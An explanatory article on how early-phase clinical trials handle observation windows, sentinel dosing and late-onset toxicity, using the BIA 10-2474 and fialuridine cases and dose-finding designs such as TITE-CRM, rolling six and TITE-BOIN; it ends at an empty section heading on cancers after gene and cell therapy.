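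But an average reveals little about how risk varies between drugs. In a hypothetical 1,000 cohorts of six people, there are six serious reactions in total. If every participant had the same risk, using a sentinel in every cohort would prevent an average of 0.005 reactions across all 1,000 cohorts. If all six reactions occurred in one cohort given a drug like TGN1412, a sentinel would prevent five of them. The case for routine use therefore depends on how often very dangerous doses reach volunteers and how well sponsors can identify them beforehand. The Royal Statistical Society asked regulators to help companies share data on serious reactions in first trials, partly to improve such predictions.

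Bonate and colleagues acknowledge that sentinel dosing would have been appropriate for TGN1412 and would have spared the other men, but they add that the first man would still have become critically ill. A lower starting dose might have protected him too, so they put more weight on animal and laboratory work, dose selection and close monitoring.

Industry's objections in Europe have centred on repeated dosing. At a meeting with regulators in Leuven in September 2018, attendees were unsure whether every multiple-dose cohort needed a sentinel. They generally thought one unnecessary if the single-dose part of the trial had already covered the same dose levels. This is reasonable for reactions that depend on peak concentration, provided sponsors allow for accumulation. For a drug with a half-life of one day, daily doses of 50 milligrams eventually produce the same peak as a single dose of 100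 milligrams. But a single dose cannot rule out harm that depends on how long exposure lasts.

The regulators at the meeting favoured giving one person the drug and another a placebo, as sentinels, at least 24 to 48 hours before dosing the others, depending on the drug's half-life. They insisted that sponsors justify any decision to omit this step. The UK regulator's representative said it did not require sentinels in every trial and would accept a suitable justification for leaving them out. In Germany, adding a missing sentinel was among the changes the regulator most often requested.

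### Cell and gene therapies

A one-day interval makes little sense for a treatment that may stay active for months or permanently. EMA excludes gene and cell therapies from its first-in-human guideline, though it considers some of the principles relevant case by case. FDA's 2015 guidance on early trials of these products advises staggering patients within cohorts as well as between them. The interval should be long enough for acute and subacute reactions to appear, and sponsors should consider how long they expect the product to remain active.

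Trials of treatments such as engineered T cells often leave several weeks between the first patients. These cells multiply after infusion and typically reach their highest numbers after one to two weeks, so even an interval based only on the peak would be much longer than a day. Doctors also can't withdraw most of these treatments after giving them, whereas a volunteer can stop taking a daily pill.

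Dosing six patients one at a time takes 20 weeks at four-week intervals and five days at one-day intervals. Even 20 weeks would be too short to reveal the harms that some gene therapies have caused years after treatment.

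## Observation windows before the next dose level

Staggering limits how many people take a new dose before its first effects appear. Once a whole cohort has taken it, investigators must decide how long to watch before anyone takes a higher dose. In its guideline, EMA asks sponsors to state the time between cohorts in the protocol but doesn't set a number of days. Sponsors can allow for a longer review if new data make one necessary, but they need approval for a substantial amendment to shorten it.

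The protocol must also define "evaluable" participants, meaning those who have completed every planned visit up to the decision, and state how many the decision requires. The relevant part of the review still includes anyone who drops out after at least one dose. EMA allows no delay in safety data, but in some cases it accepts a reduced set of drug concentrations or no data on the drug's intended effect.

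### Half-life, accumulation and duration of effect

After a single dose, the half-life shows roughly how long exposure lasts, since five half-lives leave about 3% of the drug in the body. With repeated doses, the drug builds up until the body removes as much between doses as each dose adds. If participants take a dose every τ hours and the half-life is T hours, the share of the eventual level they have reached after n doses is

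1 − 2^(−nτ/T)

Share of the eventual level reached with daily doses:

| Half-life | After 1 dose | After 5 doses | After 10 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 days | 21% | 69% | 90% |
| 14 days | 5% | 22% | 39% |

For a drug with a two-week half-life, a ten-day course without adverse effects provides little evidence about safety at the level patients would reach in long-term use. The formula also requires the half-life to be the same at every dose, which is no longer true once a drug saturates the enzymes that remove it.

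A drug's effect can last after the drug has left the body, so EMA tells sponsors to compare the half-life with the duration of action. If a drug blocks an enzyme, monitoring should continue until the enzyme's activity has returned to its starting level or an acceptable share of it. Single doses should normally have covered the exposure that repeated doses will produce before repeated dosing begins.

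### The BIA 10-2474 trial

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474 mainly to treat nerve pain. The drug blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The research company Biotrial ran the first human trial in Rennes, France.

Two official reports describe what happened. *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) gives the findings of outside experts appointed by ANSM, the French medicines agency. In *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (2016), the government inspectors d'Autume and Duhamel examine how the companies and authorities acted.

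Single doses rose from 0.25 to 100 milligrams over eight cohorts, 7 to 31 days apart, with no serious reactions. In the repeated-dose part, six people in each cohort took the drug daily and two took placebo. The plan was for each course to last ten days and for later cohorts to take up to 100 milligrams a day.

| Daily dose | Step ratio | Dosing dates | Days since previous cohort's last dose | Total dose per person |
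|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | – | 6–15 October 2015 | – | 25 mg |
| 5 mg | 2 | 28 October–6 November | 13 | 50 mg |
| 10 mg | 2 | 17–26 November | 11 | 100 mg |
| 20 mg | 2 | 9–18 December | 13 | 200 mg |
| 50 mg | 2.5 | 6–11 January 2016 | 19 | 250–300 mg |

On 10 January, the fifth day at 50 milligrams, one volunteer fell ill. A doctor saw the volunteer four times that day, and Biotrial sent them to hospital in the evening. At 8 the next morning, staff gave the other seven volunteers, five of whom were on the drug, their sixth dose. By then the sick volunteer had been in hospital for more than ten hours and had deteriorated, but Biotrial had not asked for news. It also did not tell the others about the volunteer's condition or ask whether they still wanted to take part. Bial and Biotrial stopped the dosing that afternoon.

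The first volunteer died. Four others developed neurological symptoms, and two of them still had problems with memory or coordination when they left hospital. The sixth had no symptoms.

Because Biotrial dosed the other volunteers the morning after the first went to hospital, ANSM's experts inferred that it had not considered the drug a possible cause of his illness. D'Autume and Duhamel found that Biotrial had acknowledged a possible link when he went to hospital, and judged that it had failed in its duty to protect the others.

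The protocol required a halt to escalation if at least four of the eight volunteers had severe reactions of the same kind, but it had no rule for a single life-threatening reaction or for stopping doses within a cohort. Because two of the eight took placebo, four of the six people on the drug would normally have had to react. If a dose severely harmed half of the people who took it on average, there was a 66% chance that fewer than four of the six would react. EMA's later rule of stopping after one serious reaction would have covered a single life-threatening reaction. Under its guideline, sponsors should also inform participants before any further dose.

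### What the wait in Rennes did not provide

Watching the 20-milligram cohort for longer would probably not have prevented the accident. After the trial stopped, doctors invited everyone who had taken the drug to have an examination and a brain scan, and by April 2016 they had found no related damage outside the last cohort. (Two volunteers at 10 milligrams had experienced brief spells of blurred vision, which the investigator and monitoring committee dismissed.) The dose increase was too large, and information from the volunteers' blood might have shown this in advance.

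Despite the 19-day gap, drug concentrations from the 20-milligram cohort were not available when the 50-milligram cohort began. The protocol allowed each decision to rely on concentrations from two levels below, so the latest available came from the 10-milligram cohort. The 50-milligram dose was 2.5 times the previous cohort's, but five times the highest repeated dose with measured concentrations.

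Bial had a calculation to support the step. At 10 milligrams, repeated dosing had raised exposure by a factor of about 1.7. If the same factor applied at 50 milligrams, exposure would match that of a single 85-milligram dose, and volunteers had already tolerated single doses of 100 milligrams. This satisfied a principle EMA later wrote into its guideline, that single doses should cover the exposure expected from repeated ones.

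The calculation assumed that exposure stayed proportional to dose, but ANSM's experts found that exposure rose faster than the dose from 20 milligrams a day upwards. Given the 10-hour half-life estimated from single 100-milligram doses, concentrations should have levelled off after about two daily doses, but at 50 milligrams some volunteers' concentrations were still rising slightly at the fifth and sixth doses. Bial's experts considered the variation between volunteers normal and the earlier data sufficient. D'Autume and Duhamel said they could not settle the dispute.

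The drug acted for longer than its blood concentrations alone would have suggested. The enzyme FAAH had not fully recovered 72 hours after a dose, although the drug had almost disappeared from the blood. A volunteer taking the drug daily therefore received each dose after the first while FAAH was still partly blocked.

ANSM's experts thought the drug most likely caused the harm by binding to other structures in brain cells as it gradually accumulated. This would explain why five daily doses of 50 milligrams caused harm when a single dose of 100 milligrams had not. The last cohort took 200 milligrams in four days, the same total the previous cohort had taken in ten, and the first symptoms appeared on the fifth day. This remained a hypothesis, however, because animals given very high doses had not shown the same injury.

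Both reports criticise the final dose increase for being larger than the earlier ones when it should have been smaller. Animal data had suggested that blocking FAAH completely would take 10 to 40 milligrams, but in people about 5 milligrams was enough. The experts saw no justification for continuing towards 100 milligrams once this was known. They recommended smaller dose ratios near the end of an escalation, staggered starts in repeated-dose cohorts, and enough time between cohorts to obtain drug concentrations from the dose level immediately below. They also wanted sponsors to plan for the participants with the highest exposure instead of the average.

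D'Autume and Duhamel concluded that neither the intervals nor the dose increases in the Rennes trial had broken any rule. EMA's 2017 guideline is stricter because it requires a review of the immediately preceding cohort and an exposure limit based on the highest individual value. But it makes an exception for reduced concentration data, so sponsors still have some discretion over the kind of information that was missing in Rennes.

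### Counting harm in the first cycle

Cancer trials usually have a more uniform observation window, the first treatment cycle, which generally lasts 28 days. Wages, Chiuzan and Panageas (2018), in *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents*, explain that this window suited chemotherapy, whose severe toxicities generally appear early. But harm from targeted drugs and immunotherapies can build up or start late.

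This convention persists, however. Riviere and colleagues found that more than 80% of the articles they reviewed on newer trial designs treat toxicity as a yes-or-no outcome. Conventional trials usually define that outcome as a severe event in the first cycle.

*Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* (Lee, Ursino and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in which early and late results supported different doses. Twenty lung cancer patients took the targeted drug erlotinib with the chemotherapy drug pemetrexed, at four dose levels and for up to six cycles. Three patients at level 4 had dose-limiting toxicities, which were counted only in the first one or two cycles, so the investigators recommended level 3. But toxicity in later cycles had already forced two of the six patients at level 2 to stop treatment. The recommended dose was therefore higher than one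 that a third of patients could not keep taking, though six patients are too few to estimate that share well.

A modest risk in each cycle can add up to a high risk over several cycles. In trials of another targeted drug, Lee and colleagues report a dose-limiting toxicity rate of 50% over extended treatment, well above the usual target. If a drug harms 50% of patients over six cycles, and the risk for those still unharmed is the same in each cycle, the first-cycle rate is only 11%. The dose would then pass the 3+3 rule about 89% of the time.

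Postel-Vinay and colleagues argued in 2011 that researchers should look beyond the first cycle in trials of targeted drugs. In *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials* (2018), Welsh, Spicer and Sarker examined the records of 127 patients in 15 trials at Guy's Hospital in London for side effects in the first six cycles that were possibly related to treatment. Sixty patients took a targeted drug alone, and 67 took combinations that included chemotherapy.

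Five patients on targeted drugs had a grade 3 (severe) side effect, and three of them had their first one after cycle 1. With so few patients, the true share of late cases could be from about 15% to 95%. The evidence from chemotherapy combinations is firmer, and it doesn't favour the convention either. Of the 24 patients with grade 3 side effects, 58% had their first one after cycle 1. However, the trials did not systematically record abnormal blood tests that caused no symptoms. Low blood counts are common early in chemotherapy, so the true share of late cases may be smaller.

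Welsh and colleagues also identified 17 events that met the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity, regardless of when they occurred. Seven of them (41%) came after the first cycle and so would not have counted towards escalation decisions.

### How much a longer window would catch

Immunotherapy side effects often begin after the 28-day window has closed. Wages and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 576 patients with advanced melanoma who received nivolumab, a drug that helps immune cells attack tumours. The median time to onset ranged from 5.0 weeks for skin reactions to 15.1 weeks for kidney reactions. For pembrolizumab, a similar drug, medians ranged from 1.3 months for liver inflammation to 3.5 months for diarrhoea.

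Since half of all cases begin after the median, a four-week window would miss more than half of every one of these reactions. Working out how much more requires an assumption about how onset times spread around the median. One simple choice is an exponential distribution, in which a case that has not yet appeared is equally likely to appear in any coming week. If the median is m, the share of cases that appear within a window w is

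F(w) = 1 − 2^(−w/m)

But immune reactions may need time to develop, which would make very early cases rarer. A log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, allows for this. With a standard deviation of 0.7 on that scale, the middle half of kidney cases would begin between about 9 and 24 weeks.

| Reaction and assumed distribution | Caught in 28 days | Caught in 84 days | Window needed to catch 90% |
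|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, exponential | 43% | 81% | 17 weeks |
| Skin, log-normal | 38% | 89% | 12 weeks |
| Kidney, exponential | 17% | 42% | 50 weeks |
| Kidney, log-normal | 3% | 37% | 37 weeks |

Tripling the window would catch most skin reactions but still miss more than half of kidney reactions. For kidney reactions at 28 days, the two distributions give estimates that differ by a factor of about six, so the median alone is a poor guide to how much a short window catches. The medians may also be too low because they leave out reactions that would have started after follow-up ended. They include mild reactions as well, but escalation depends mainly on severe ones, which may have different timing.

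Suppose a new drug eventually caused severe kidney reactions in 30% of patients, with the exponential timing above. A cohort of three would have an 86% chance of showing no reactions in 28 days and a 66% chance in 84 days. If every reaction appeared within the observation window, the chance would be 34%.

A trial could instead keep the short window and set a lower limit on harm within it. If only 17% of cases appear in 28 days, limiting eventual harm to 30% of patients means allowing harm in no more than 5% by day 28. Small cohorts are not enough to enforce this limit, because a dose that eventually harmed 60% of patients would still have a 53% chance of showing no harm in six patients by day 28.

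Late harm matters most to the choice of dose when higher doses cause more of it. Ipilimumab, another immunotherapy, caused more immune-related reactions at 10 milligrams per kilogram than at 3. For nivolumab and similar drugs, reaction rates varied relatively little across a wide range of doses, so a longer window might not have changed the chosen dose, though it would still have given patients a better idea of the risks. In a review of 13 early trials of such immunotherapies, only one trial recorded any dose-limiting toxicity as its protocol defined it. The drugs may have been well tolerated, or many reactions may have come too late to count.

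Some recent immunotherapy trials have extended the window, but patients with advanced cancer often leave a trial before a long window closes. In the trials at Guy's Hospital, only 27 of the 60 patients on targeted drugs began a third cycle; the others stopped because of toxicity or because their cancer had progressed. At that rate, investigators in a new trial would have to enrol about seven patients for three to begin a third cycle. This is one reason some designs also use partial follow-up from patients whose window is still open.

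## Escalating while some outcomes are still pending

New patients often arrive before earlier ones have finished their observation window. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial that enrols one patient a week and watches each for 28 days. When the fifth patient arrives, the first has just finished, but the second, third and fourth have had 21, 14 and 7 days of follow-up. Investigators have to choose the fifth patient's dose with three of the four outcomes unresolved.

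The number of pending outcomes depends on how fast patients arrive and how long the window is. *Bayesian Data Augmentation Dose Finding with Continual Reassessment Method and Delayed Toxicity* (Liu, Yin and Yuan, 2013) describes an oesophageal cancer trial with a three-month window and about three new patients a month, so around nine outcomes could be pending at once. With one new patient every three months, no outcomes would have been pending when the next patient arrived.

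### Waiting for outcomes or ignoring them

The safest choice is to stop enrolment until every outcome is known, but this can make a trial very long. Tighiouart, Liu and Rogatko (2014), in *Escalation with Overdose Control Using Time to Toxicity*, simulated trials of 48 patients treated one at a time. With an average of four arrivals per observation window, the median trial lasted 62 windows if investigators waited for each outcome and 14 if they didn't. For a 28-day window, that is 4.7 years compared with just over one. Waiting adds less time when patients enter in cohorts of three, because their windows overlap.

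Investigators could instead keep enrolling and ignore the pending patients, either by leaving them out of the calculation or by counting them as unharmed, but both methods distort the result. Suppose a dose harms 30% of patients, with cases spread evenly over the window, and 20 patients have finished the window while another 20 are halfway through. On average, six patients in the first group and three in the second will have been harmed, leaving 17 pending.

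Leaving out the 17 patients whose outcomes are pending gives 9 cases of harm in 23 patients, or 39%. This is too high because harmed patients are counted as soon as the harm appears, while unharmed patients are counted only at the end of the window. Counting the 17 as unharmed gives 9 in 40, or 23%, which is too low because some of them will be harmed before their window ends.

### Partial credit for partial follow-up

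Cheung and Chappell (2000), in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities*, proposed counting pending patients in part. Their time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM) extends the continual reassessment method, which chooses each dose from an updated curve of toxicity against dose. A patient followed without harm for time t of a window T gets the weight

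w = t/T

and contributes 1 − w·p to the likelihood, which measures how well a possible toxicity rate p fits the results. A harmed patient has a weight of 1 and contributes p, however early the harm appeared.

For a patient 14 days into a 28-day window, w is 0.5. If p is 0.3, the contribution is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. It would be 1 on the day of the dose, when the patient provides no information, and 0.7 after a full window without harm. In the example with 40 patients, weighting each of the 17 pending patients at 0.5 gives a best-fitting rate of 30%, which is correct.

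The gain is smaller in a real trial, but still useful. Suppose the first four patients enter a week apart at the same dose, and none has been harmed when the fifth arrives. If we count only the one patient who has finished follow-up, the results fit a 10% toxicity rate 1.3 times as well as a 30% rate. Partially counting the other three raises the ratio to 1.8, and it would be 2.7 if all four had finished.

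Tighiouart and colleagues object to counting harm on the second day the same as harm on the last day. Their method lowers the next dose further when harm comes early. This helps if higher doses cause harm sooner, but if the timing is the same at every dose, it doesn't indicate how toxic a dose is.

### When harm comes late

The weight t/T is right only if harm is equally likely to appear at any point in the window. If only 10% of cases appear in the first half, a patient who is unharmed on day 14 should contribute 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97, not 0.85. Using t/T would count that patient as nearly half of a completed outcome instead of about a twelfth.

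The error is worst early in a trial. If 100 patients were all halfway through the window at a dose with a 30% toxicity rate, about three would have been harmed so far. With the other 97 each given a weight of 0.5, the best estimate of the toxicity rate would be 6%, a fifth of the true rate. An estimate that low would usually lead to a higher dose.

Liu and colleagues tested a less extreme case, in which 70% of harm came in the second half of a three-month window. Each simulated trial had 36 patients in cohorts of three, with a new cohort every two weeks or so. They used a version of TITE-CRM that adjusts its weights as harm appears. These are the results when the third of six doses was the right one:

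| Approach to pending patients | Chose the right dose | Patients given a higher dose | No dose recommended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for every outcome | 62% | 9.0 | 0.2% | 36.4 months |
| Leave them out | 48% | 4.0 | 13.7% | 8.2 months |
| TITE-CRM | 56% | 15.5 | 0.5% | 9.0 months |
| Fill in missing outcomes | 56% | 10.4 | 1.2% | 8.9 months |

TITE-CRM cut the trial to a quarter of its length, but 6.5 more patients received too high a dose. Late harm explains only part of this excess, since TITE-CRM still gave 13.0 patients too high a dose when Liu and colleagues spread harm evenly over the window. Most of the excess seems to come from choosing doses with so many outcomes pending. When cohorts arrived half as often, the three faster approaches performed about equally well.

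The last row is Liu and colleagues' own method, which treats pending outcomes as missing data and estimates them repeatedly from the dose and the time already observed. If F is the share of harm that should have appeared by now, an unharmed patient's remaining risk is

p(1 − F)/(1 − p·F)

If the overall probability of harm, p, is 0.3, a participant unharmed so far still has an 18% chance of later harm if half of the harm should have appeared by then, and a 28% chance if only a tenth should have. The method also estimates the timing of harm from the cases in the trial.

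In the oesophageal cancer trial, this method lowered the dose before anyone had been harmed. On day 57, six patients were under observation and none had finished. The estimated toxicity rate at the lowest dose rose from 17% to 32% because so many outcomes were still unknown, so the next cohort returned to that dose. By day 91, the first three patients had almost finished observation without harm, and the estimate fell to 3%. Escalation resumed until all three patients at the fourth level had dose-limiting toxicities, and the trial settled on the third level.

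### Weights, minimum follow-up and pauses

Investigators who know roughly when harm appears can change the weights to match. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials* (Van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues, 2020) describes a lung cancer trial of the drug olaparib with a one-year window. The team expected about half of the toxicities, such as low blood counts, to appear within three months, and the rest, such as lung inflammation, to appear later. So they let the weight rise to 0.5 over the first three months and to 1 over the next nine.

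This gives early follow-up more weight than t/T, which would be 0.25 at three months. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial that gave it even more. Patients had a weight of 60% after 8 weeks of a 52-week window, compared with 15% under t/T. If harm turned out to be evenly spread over the window, that weight would be four times what it should be. Other weights correct the problem only if investigators have good evidence on when harm occurs, which they rarely have for a new drug.

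A minimum follow-up period requires less knowledge. In the olaparib trial, at least three patients each needed three months of exposure before the dose could rise. In CHARIOT, a trial combining radiotherapy and chemotherapy with a new drug, the first three patients had to complete a 24-week window before anyone took a higher dose.

Such rules can be ambiguous. A trial of cisplatin for pancreatic cancer used TITE-CRM with a nine-week window and required two patients to finish it before each escalation. Yin and colleagues found that the fifth patient received a higher dose when only the first had finished. They suggest that the investigators may instead have accepted a combined 18 weeks of follow-up across patients. The dates that Liu and colleagues list for the first four patients give a combined follow-up of about 18 weeks.

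At that trial's highest dose, four of eight patients had dose-limiting toxicities and left the study 23 to 46 days after starting. Seven patients had already started that dose when the second of these toxicities appeared. The trial took 75 weeks, and Yin and colleagues estimate that waiting for complete follow-up would have taken 162 weeks. That figure is for 18 patients treated one at a time for nine weeks each, so the time saved compared with a trial using cohorts of three would be smaller.

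The remaining fix is to pause enrolment when too many outcomes are still pending. In *Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method*, Polley (2011) found that TITE-CRM escalates too aggressively when patients arrive quickly and toxicities appear late, and proposed a pause based on follow-up time. In *Monitoring late-onset toxicities in phase I trials*, Bekele, Ji and colleagues (2008) instead proposed pausing when the predicted risk at the next doses is too high.

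Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a pause is worthwhile. Investigators work out the next dose twice, once assuming every pending patient will be harmed and once assuming none will. If both calculations give the same dose, waiting would not change the decision.

For example, the BOIN limits for a 30% target are 24% and 36%. If three of six patients have been harmed and two are pending, the final rate will be at least 50%, so the dose should be lowered now. If one of six has been harmed and one is pending, the final rate will be either 17%, in which case the dose should be raised, or 33%, in which case it should stay the same. Early in a trial, almost any pending outcome can change the decision.

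### Rolling six and TITE-BOIN

Clinics can also handle pending outcomes with fixed rules that need no calculation during the trial. The rolling-six design, published in 2008 to shorten children's cancer trials, adapts the 3+3 rule. Instead of stopping after three patients, the clinic can enrol up to six at the same dose while earlier outcomes are pending. In the version that Yin and colleagues describe, the rules are:

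- Raise the dose if none of three to six patients, or at most one of six, has had a dose-limiting toxicity.
- Lower the dose as soon as two patients have had one.

Rolling six saves the most time when one of the first three patients is harmed. The 3+3 rule would then require three more patients at that dose, and they may already be under observation. However, more people can take a dangerous dose before the first harm appears. If a dose harms half of patients late in the window, an average of three of six patients will be harmed under rolling six, compared with 1.5 of three under 3+3.

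In *Model of a Queuing Approach for Patient Accrual*, Frankel, Chung and colleagues (2020) modelled a way to manage the patient queue that would shorten both 3+3 and rolling-six trials without exceeding their limits on patient risk.

*Time-to-event Bayesian optimal interval design* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2018) proposes a time-to-event version of BOIN (TITE-BOIN) that also accounts for how long pending patients have been followed. Staff look up the dose decision in a table, using the numbers of patients treated, harmed and pending at the current dose. If more than half of the outcomes at that dose are pending, they usually pause enrolment, but they can lower the dose without pausing if they have observed enough harm.

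Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, give the table for a 20% target. These are the entries for nine patients treated and one harmed:

| Outcomes pending | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Raise the dose |
| 3 | Raise it if combined follow-up is at least 0.77 windows; otherwise stay |
| 4 | Raise it if combined follow-up is at least 2.15 windows; otherwise stay |
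| 5 or more | Pause enrolment |

With a 28-day window, 0.77 windows is about 22 days. Three pending patients who arrived a week apart would have a combined 42 days of follow-up when the next patient arrived a week later, so the dose would rise.

By default, TITE-BOIN also assumes that harm is spread evenly over the window. The paper on *BE-BOIN*, a related design, reports that results are remarkably robust when this assumption is wrong, and suggests giving more weight to the later part of the window if late harm is likely. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report that TITE-BOIN is about as accurate as TITE-CRM, controls overdosing better and is easier to use. Yuan and colleagues note that TITE-CRM is less likely to underdose patients because it is more aggressive.

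### Barnett and colleagues' comparison

Statisticians who propose a new design usually test it under conditions that suit it. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) compared eight methods under the same conditions, simulating 5,000 trials of each method in each of 17 scenarios. Each trial had six possible doses and up to 30 patients, who entered in cohorts of three and were followed for three six-week cycles. A new cohort entered every six weeks, so outcomes from the previous two cohorts could still be pending. The target was a 39% toxicity rate over all three cycles, equivalent to 30% in the first.

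They ran the trials first with few stopping rules and then with a realistic set. The table gives results under the realistic rules. Trial length and number of patients are averages over four scenarios, and the last column covers a scenario in which every dose was too toxic.

| Method | Length in weeks | Patients | Stopped for safety when every dose was too toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TITE-CRM | 45 | 17 | 63% |
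| TITE-CRM with two parameters | 39 | 14 | 73% |
| Interval-censored survival | 46 | 17 | 29% |
| Proportional odds | 41 | 15 | 50% |
| Total toxicity profile | 29 | 9 | 72% |
| TITE-BOIN | 38 | 18 | 48% |
| Time-to-event toxicity interval | 57 | 16 | 51% |
| Rolling toxicity interval | 63 | 16 | 53% |

No method was best at choosing the dose in every scenario. With few stopping rules, two-parameter TITE-CRM chose the lowest dose 87% of the time when it was correct, while the proportional odds method chose it 41% of the time and gave an average of 14 patients unsafe doses. When the fourth dose was correct, the proportional odds method chose it 62% of the time, the survival method 47%, and the rest less than 30%. That scenario was hard because neighbouring doses had similar toxicity, and even a benchmark that used each patient's response to every dose was right only about half of the time.

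In another scenario, first-cycle toxicity jumped from 5% at the third dose to 80% at the fourth. TITE-BOIN and the two toxicity interval methods, which do not assume a smooth dose-toxicity curve, correctly selected the third dose in 83–93% of trials. But most of the eight methods gave the third and fourth doses to similar numbers of patients. A rule excluding any dose with clear early evidence of excessive toxicity greatly reduced the number of patients who received the fourth.

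When the lowest dose was the right one, two-parameter TITE-CRM with safety rules wrongly stopped half of its trials because that dose looked unsafe. Without the rules, it had done best in that scenario. In general, TITE-BOIN and the toxicity interval methods gave unsafe doses to more patients. Barnett and colleagues attribute this to the settings they had chosen to improve accuracy. With the designers' original settings, these methods overdosed fewer patients but were much worse at finding the right dose when that dose was high.

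Barnett and colleagues rank the interval-censored survival method first overall and two-parameter TITE-CRM second. The survival method estimates the risk in each cycle separately for patients who were unharmed in earlier cycles, so it doesn't need a weight. But its first place is doubtful, because the simulated data followed its assumptions more closely than those of TITE-CRM, and it stopped only 29% of trials in which every dose was too toxic.

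The comparison also provides little evidence about late harm. At a dose with the target rate, 77% of the harm occurred in the first of the three cycles. TITE-CRM gave a patient a weight of one third after one clean cycle, when about three quarters of the harm would already have appeared. Its weights were therefore too cautious, whereas the method is dangerous when harm comes late because its weights are then not cautious enough. The eight methods included the rolling toxicity interval design, which extends rolling six, but not rolling six itself.

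### How often trials use these designs

Few trials use these designs relative to the number that statisticians have proposed. Riviere and colleagues counted 115 papers with new designs that allow for late toxicity. Yin and colleagues found only 141 trials published up to March 2023 that had used a design for pending outcomes, and all but three were cancer trials. Rolling six accounted for 76 and versions of TITE-CRM for 61. Only one used TITE-BOIN, and its results had not yet been published. In a later kidney cancer trial, *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab*, the investigators chose TITE-BOIN with a nine-week window because they expected late harm from the three-drug combination.

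Trials use the two popular designs, rolling-six and TITE-CRM, for different purposes. Only 7% of rolling-six trials had an observation window longer than the first treatment cycle, so most used the design to keep enrolling during an ordinary window. The share for TITE-CRM trials was 70% in the review's main text but 52% in its abstract. Their median window was 12 weeks, and the longest was two years.

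Workload probably explains much of the preference for rolling six, which needs only counts of patients. Van Werkhoven and colleagues say that a team's first TITE-CRM trial takes several months to design, often before any grant has paid for the statisticians' time. Once the trial opens, staff need current data and a new calculation whenever a patient enrols. Hospitals often enter data late, so the Netherlands Cancer Institute keeps a small separate database with only the information needed to choose the next dose.

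Published TITE-CRM trials also provide little evidence on whether their weights were right. Of the 61 trials, 33 used weights based on the assumption that harm was spread evenly over the window, and nine used other weights. Most of the 61 did not report when dose-limiting toxicities occurred, so later investigators cannot use those trials to choose better weights. Only five gave enough detail for Yin and colleagues to reproduce the final analysis, whereas every rolling-six trial with published results did.

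## Harm that appears after the observation window

Every design for pending outcomes relies on harm appearing before the observation window closes. Some harm takes months or years to appear, which is longer than any team could wait before its next step, so teams need another source of warning.

### Fialuridine

Fialuridine was a drug for chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. It resembles a building block of DNA, and the virus copies itself poorly after taking it up. In 1993 it caused liver failure in seven of the 15 patients in a trial at the US National Institutes of Health, and five of them died. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) covers that trial and the shorter ones before it.

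| Trial | Daily dose (mg per kg) | Length of course | Largest planned total (mg per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with HIV and hepatitis B | 0.1–1 | 14 days | 14 |
| First NIH trial, hepatitis B only | 0.05–0.5 | 28 days | 14 |
| Second NIH trial, 1993 | 0.1 or 0.25 | 24 weeks | 42 |

The 1993 trial used a lower daily dose than the previous trial, but the course was six times as long and the largest planned total dose was three times as high. A patient on 0.25 milligrams a day would pass the earlier maximum total of 14 milligrams at the end of the eighth week. Until then, side effects were mild and the amount of virus in patients' blood fell steeply, but patients began to get worse after the ninth week.

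Ten patients, who had all taken the drug in the first NIH trial, started treatment between 23 March and 21 April. By late June, three had stopped because of side effects. The investigators met the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, on 22 June and decided to continue for another week, partly because six of the ten no longer had detectable virus. Three days later, a man who had stopped the drug 17 days earlier was hospitalized with liver failure. NIH halted the trial the next day.

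All seven patients with liver failure had taken fialuridine for more than two months, while the five who had taken it for less than a month stayed well. Stopping the drug came too late for some people who still felt fine. Institute of Medicine investigators describe a man who had no new complaints and good liver function on 26 June and died on 16 July.

The trial's medical report, *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (fiau)* (1995), attributes the illness to probable damage to mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Such damage would explain why basing the wait on the drug's half-life could not have worked. A new blood test in June 1993 put the half-life at 28–30 hours instead of the 1–4 hours previously assumed, but even with the longer half-life, drug levels would have stopped rising within about a week.

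A 59-year-old man had died earlier, four months after finishing his 28-day course in the first NIH trial, with fatty liver, an inflamed pancreas and a build-up of lactic acid. That trial followed patients for six months, so his death fell within its observation window. But he had also had gallbladder surgery, and after discussions with pathologists, NIH officials and the FDA, nobody attributed the death to fialuridine. Another man developed nerve damage five months after his last dose, but he had had similar symptoms years before. Remembering the first man's illness did help the investigators recognise the second case of liver failure within a day.

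People disagreed about whether anyone could have prevented the deaths. An NIH panel called them "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994), while the FDA formally warned the investigators and companies about breaches of the protocol and reporting rules. Public Citizen (1993), a consumer group, accused Lilly of covering up data on liver damage. The Institute of Medicine found no negligence, and calculated that comparing earlier deaths with the number expected would probably not have stopped the trial.

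Its account does identify one weakness that could have been corrected without knowing about mitochondria. Ten patients started within 30 days, without the usual delay to watch for toxicity. If two had started and the others had waited 14 weeks, only two people would have had the long course before the first liver failure. Increasing the duration sixfold was a large step, even at a lower daily dose.

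### Cancers after gene and cell therapy

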